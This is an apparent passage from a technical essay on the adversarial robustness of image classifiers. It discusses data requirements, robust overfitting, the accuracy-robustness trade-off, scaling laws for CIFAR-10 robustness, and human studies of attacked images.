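But most of each weight is noise from that one example. The average absolute weight is about 4, so an L∞ attacker with ε = 0.25 can lower the score by about 10,200, which changes roughly half of the labels. If we average 25 examples instead, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 1, and the average absolute weight falls to about 1.2. The same attack then lowers the score by about 2,900 and changes almost none of the labels.

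Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of training examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough for robust accuracy, as long as ε is at most 1/4 and not extremely small. They also prove that when the number of examples is below a threshold proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The proof uses a single perturbation for each class, so the adversarial examples transfer between all classifiers trained on too little data.

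Experiments on images show a similar gap. An adversarially trained WideResNet correctly classified nearly all attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but only 47% of attacked test images. When researchers added more training images to a dataset of photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

The amount of data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data, though. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1 erases any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples for robustness. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding step to an MNIST network gave it almost the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. Photographs fit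 neither data model, so we can't use the theorems to work out how many images CIFAR-10 would need.

Synthetic images complicate the explanation further. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network entirely on synthetic images and reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best leaderboard network trained without additional images reaches 58.09%. If an image generator learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, its output adds no information about the classes except what the generator's design contributes. The lower bound applies to every learning procedure, including one that trains a generator first. So the original images probably contained enough information for much more robustness than adversarial training achieved by using them directly.

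### Robust overfitting

Networks also become less robust on test images if adversarial training goes on too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and colleagues (2020) trained a network with perturbations of up to 8/255 and reduced the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) after 100 and 150 epochs. Under ten-step PGD, the network misclassified 43.2% of test images shortly after the first reduction and 51.4% by the end of training, although its loss on attacked training images had kept falling. This effect, called robust overfitting, is more gradual than the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training and happens even when the training attack is strong.

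Stopping at the best epoch avoids the eight-point loss, but the network still fails on 43.2% of the images, so robust overfitting can't explain most of the shortfall.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose a reason for the decline. They distinguish features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, from features that belong to only one class. In their account, the network learns both kinds at first and later drops the shared ones.

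Each logit is a weighted sum of the features in the network's last hidden layer, so we can measure how much classes share features by comparing what contributes to their logits. For each class, we list how much every feature contributes to the correct logit, averaged over attacked test images. If the lists for two classes have a high cosine similarity, the network relies on the same features for both. Adding up the positive similarities over all pairs of classes gives one number for the whole network.

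A PreAct-ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs reached its highest robust accuracy on test images at epoch 108. Its use of shared features rose until then and had clearly fallen by the end of training. The same pattern appeared with other datasets, architectures and norms. In one example, the network at its peak responded to a whole car, including a wheel, while the final network responded only to the roof and misclassified the attacked image.

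Features shared between classes help early in training. Suppose wheels add 3 to the logits of both "automobile" and "truck", a car roof adds 1 to "automobile", and the other eight classes get 0. The probability of "automobile" is 66%, compared with 23% without the wheels. Wei and colleagues argue that later in training, when the loss is already small, wheels become a disadvantage because they also raise the probability of "truck", which a one-hot target sets to zero.

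That argument is incomplete. A wheel feature that raises both logits equally leaves the gap between them unchanged and still lowers the probabilities of the other eight classes, so it reduces the loss at every stage. The shared feature must have some other disadvantage, such as an attacker's ability to alter it. Wei and colleagues include the attack in a proof for a synthetic data model, where training is more likely to eliminate shared features if the perturbation budget is larger. Robust overfitting is indeed worse with a budget of 8/255 than with one of 2/255.

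Distillation provides a better test because it uses softer targets. These are another network's probabilities, which might give "truck" a small share for a picture of a car. Earlier work had raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% this way. When Wei and colleagues used distillation, the use of shared features hardly differed between the best epoch and the last, and there was less overfitting. However, softer targets may also make it harder to memorise individual training images, and Wei and colleagues name such memorisation as part of the problem. Separating the two effects would require preserving the shared features without changing the targets.

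### A conflict with ordinary accuracy

Perhaps a classifier can't be both robust and accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the two goals conflict for a simple kind of data. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label $y$ (1 or −1) with probability $p$, and many weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

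Let $p$ = 0.95 and η = 0.03, with 10,000 faint features. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every faint feature by 2η against the label, which cuts that accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

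No other classifier can avoid the conflict. After the attack, a positive input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an ordinary negative input whose strong feature happens to be wrong. To be right about the second, a classifier has to follow the faint features, and then it is wrong about the first. If its ordinary error rate is δ, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

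With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacked inputs are not proper adversarial examples, because the attack has made the other class more likely and a classifier is right to change its answer. They still count under the definition used here, which requires only that a correct answer become wrong within the budget. But they are more like photographs altered to show a different object than photographs with invisible noise.

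Another reply is that image datasets don't fit this model. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the L∞ distances between images of different classes in standard datasets are several times the usual attack budget ε. Suppose every pair of images from different classes is at least $2r$ apart, and ε is smaller than $r$. An attacked image is then within ε of its original but more than $r$ from every image of another class, so a classifier that labels each point by the nearest image in the dataset would be perfectly accurate and robust on that dataset. The paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and attributes it to current training methods.

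However, that classifier needs to know the test images in advance. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a new image can be far from every other class and even further from the known images of its own. For example, if a new cat is 0.5 away from the nearest cat in the training set and 0.3 away from the nearest dog, the nearest-image rule calls it a dog, even though the classes are well separated.

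In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, even the closest pair from opposite classes would typically differ by more than 4 in at least one faint feature, about 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. Yet accuracy and robustness provably conflict in this model. In high dimensions, random samples are far apart even when the distributions they come from overlap almost completely. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* acknowledges that its measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness for the whole distribution. They show that a suitable classifier exists for the images in a dataset, but not that anyone could learn it from the training images alone.

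Results from real networks don't settle the question. Bunzel found ordinarily trained counterparts, with the same or a similar architecture, for 184 robust networks. Only two of the robust networks were more accurate than their counterparts on ordinary images, each by about 0.4 points, and additional training images may hide a loss of accuracy even in those two.

### How far would scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much of the shortfall larger networks and more data could remove. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from several generators. They scored the quality of the images by the Fréchet inception distance, $F$, which is zero if the statistics of the synthetic images match those of real ones. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training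 images:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators that the researchers had left out of the fit. A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under PGD, which is typically about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

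The formula led to a better use of computing power. An earlier record holder had 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters that was trained on more images reached 71.59%. The largest run, which used 366 million parameters and 500 million images (including repeats), set the leaderboard record of 73.71%.

For that network, with $F$ at about 1.7, the formula predicts an accuracy of 74% and shows where the loss comes from.

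| Part of the loss | Amount | Accuracy gained if it were zero |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.06 | 4 points |
| Limited number of images | 0.07 | 6 points |
| Imperfect synthetic images | 0.08 | 6 points |
| Constant | 0.48 | – |

Removing the first three parts would leave only the constant and raise robust accuracy to about 90%. With the best generator in the study ($F$ = 1.65), robust accuracy would reach only about 84%, even with unlimited parameters and images.

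Progress towards that ceiling would be very slow. Because the exponents are small, halving the first part takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of images, so halving both parts takes over 350 times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Theory also suggests that robustness needs large networks. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), the less a classifier's output may change when its input changes, the more parameters it needs.

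The estimate of the ceiling depends on extrapolation. The straight line between loss and accuracy fits the trained networks well, but the best of them had a loss of about 0.70, and the ceiling is at a loss of 0.48. The line also can't be taken too literally, since it reaches 100% accuracy while the loss is still 0.34. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted an alternative formula, whose constant of 0.52 would put the ceiling at about 87% accuracy.

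### Can people still read the attacked images?

A ceiling below 100% makes sense if some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence. The three team members then labelled the unattacked versions.

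On average, people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images they were shown, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. Assuming people would also correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants recognised it, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class, for example because a horse now looked like a dog. The others had become too unclear to recognise. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

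The study tested only three colleagues, who never labelled the 7,371 images they were assumed to get right. They did about a quarter worse on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they would have mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of these small pictures without any attack. The attack was also designed to fool the network. An attack aimed at human vision might fool people more often, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness in the sense used for networks.

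Invalid images account for only a minority of the remaining failures, even by the researchers' own count. The other 1,902 images, 19% of the test set, were still recognisable and still fooled the network, so they are adversarial examples in the full sense. The close match between the people's accuracy and the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence, because the formula uses no information about how people see the images.

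Later work supports the observation that small perturbation budgets can change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes CIFAR-100 images attacked with perturbations of at most 8/255, in which people overwhelmingly saw a road instead of a house and consistently saw a mountain instead of the sea. The note was written to support a disputed defence after a critical evaluation, and a few striking pictures don't show how common such changes are.

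In 2026, Paiton and colleagues published attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 network that look ambiguous to people. A ship altered by an L2 length of 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by 1.2 was still clearly a horse. The benchmark allows some changes longer than either of these, up to about 1.74. The examples show that a norm can't separate changes that alter an object from those that don't.

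People often notice a perturbation without being fooled by it. In the human trials in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants rarely detected attacks with small budgets but were much better at detecting larger ones. The paper suggests that perturbations of 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as successful attacks. If so, the usual budget is too large for testing invisible changes, whether or not the original label still fits the image.

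### What has happened to the forecast?

Nobody has yet come close enough to 90% to test the ceiling. The leaderboard record is still 73.71%, and Wu and colleagues report only 1.3 points more for their vision transformer. According to the formula, a WideResNet would need about three times the computation of the record run to gain that much. The result is therefore consistent with slow progress, but one transformer isn't enough to tell whether that architecture has the same ceiling.

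Bartoldson and colleagues expected better generators, architectures and training algorithms to help, but the formula includes only generator quality as a variable. The networks used to fit it are all WideResNets that downsample in the same way, end in a softmax and were trained with the same procedure. If one of these choices limited robustness in every network, the fitted constant would include its effect, so we can't assume the constant reflects only invalid images or the difficulty of CIFAR-10. If fitting the same formula to networks with alias-free downsampling gave a clearly lower constant, that would be evidence that aliasing contributes to the ceiling.

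### Does adversarial training repair a cause or compensate for it?

Adversarial training can teach a network to limit the effects of aliasing, but it can't remove the cause. The downsampling layers still keep only every second value, so a high-frequency pattern that reached them would still turn into a lower-frequency one. Robust networks show less aliasing because their weights let less of the high-frequency pattern through. Similarly, the faint patterns known as non-robust features are still in the data, but training makes the network rely on them less.

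If the network has to use some of its capacity and training data to compensate, that could be one reason why robustness needs so many parameters and images, although the scaling experiments don't test this. Compensation would also explain why protection weakens beyond the training budget, since the network has learned to withstand only perturbations of the size used in training. A complete repair should protect better against larger perturbations, though even a perfect classifier has to change its answer when a perturbation changes the object.

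Salvatore and colleagues measured how far the repair goes for one proposed cause, the enormous variety of images that a network assigns to each class. Starting from random static, they changed the pixels until the network was more than 90% confident in a chosen class. They repeated this many times and computed how many dimensions the resulting images varied in, using the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of their covariance matrix:

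$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The result is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 3,072 if it is spread evenly over all pixel values. For photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class, it is about 10. For an ordinary network, it was about 3,060, and the images the network classified as cats with high confidence still looked like static. For the most robust networks, it was about 250. Adversarial training removed most of the excess, but the images still varied in about 25 times as many dimensions as real photographs.

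The change lagged behind the gains in robust accuracy. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the figure still ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class, and none of the images were recognisable. In one with 71.07%, it had fallen to 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and people could recognise the animals in the pictures the method produced for these classes. Adversarial training can evidently make a network considerably more robust while leaving most of this excess in place, so it seems to compensate for the excess more than repair it. The most robust networks show at least a partial repair for a few classes.

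The 90% confidence threshold makes the comparison less exact. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about real photographs, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident. For a robust network, the method therefore samples images with much higher confidence scores than real photographs typically get, and this region could be narrower just because the threshold is harder to reach. Comparing each network at its own typical confidence would show how much of the reduction remains.
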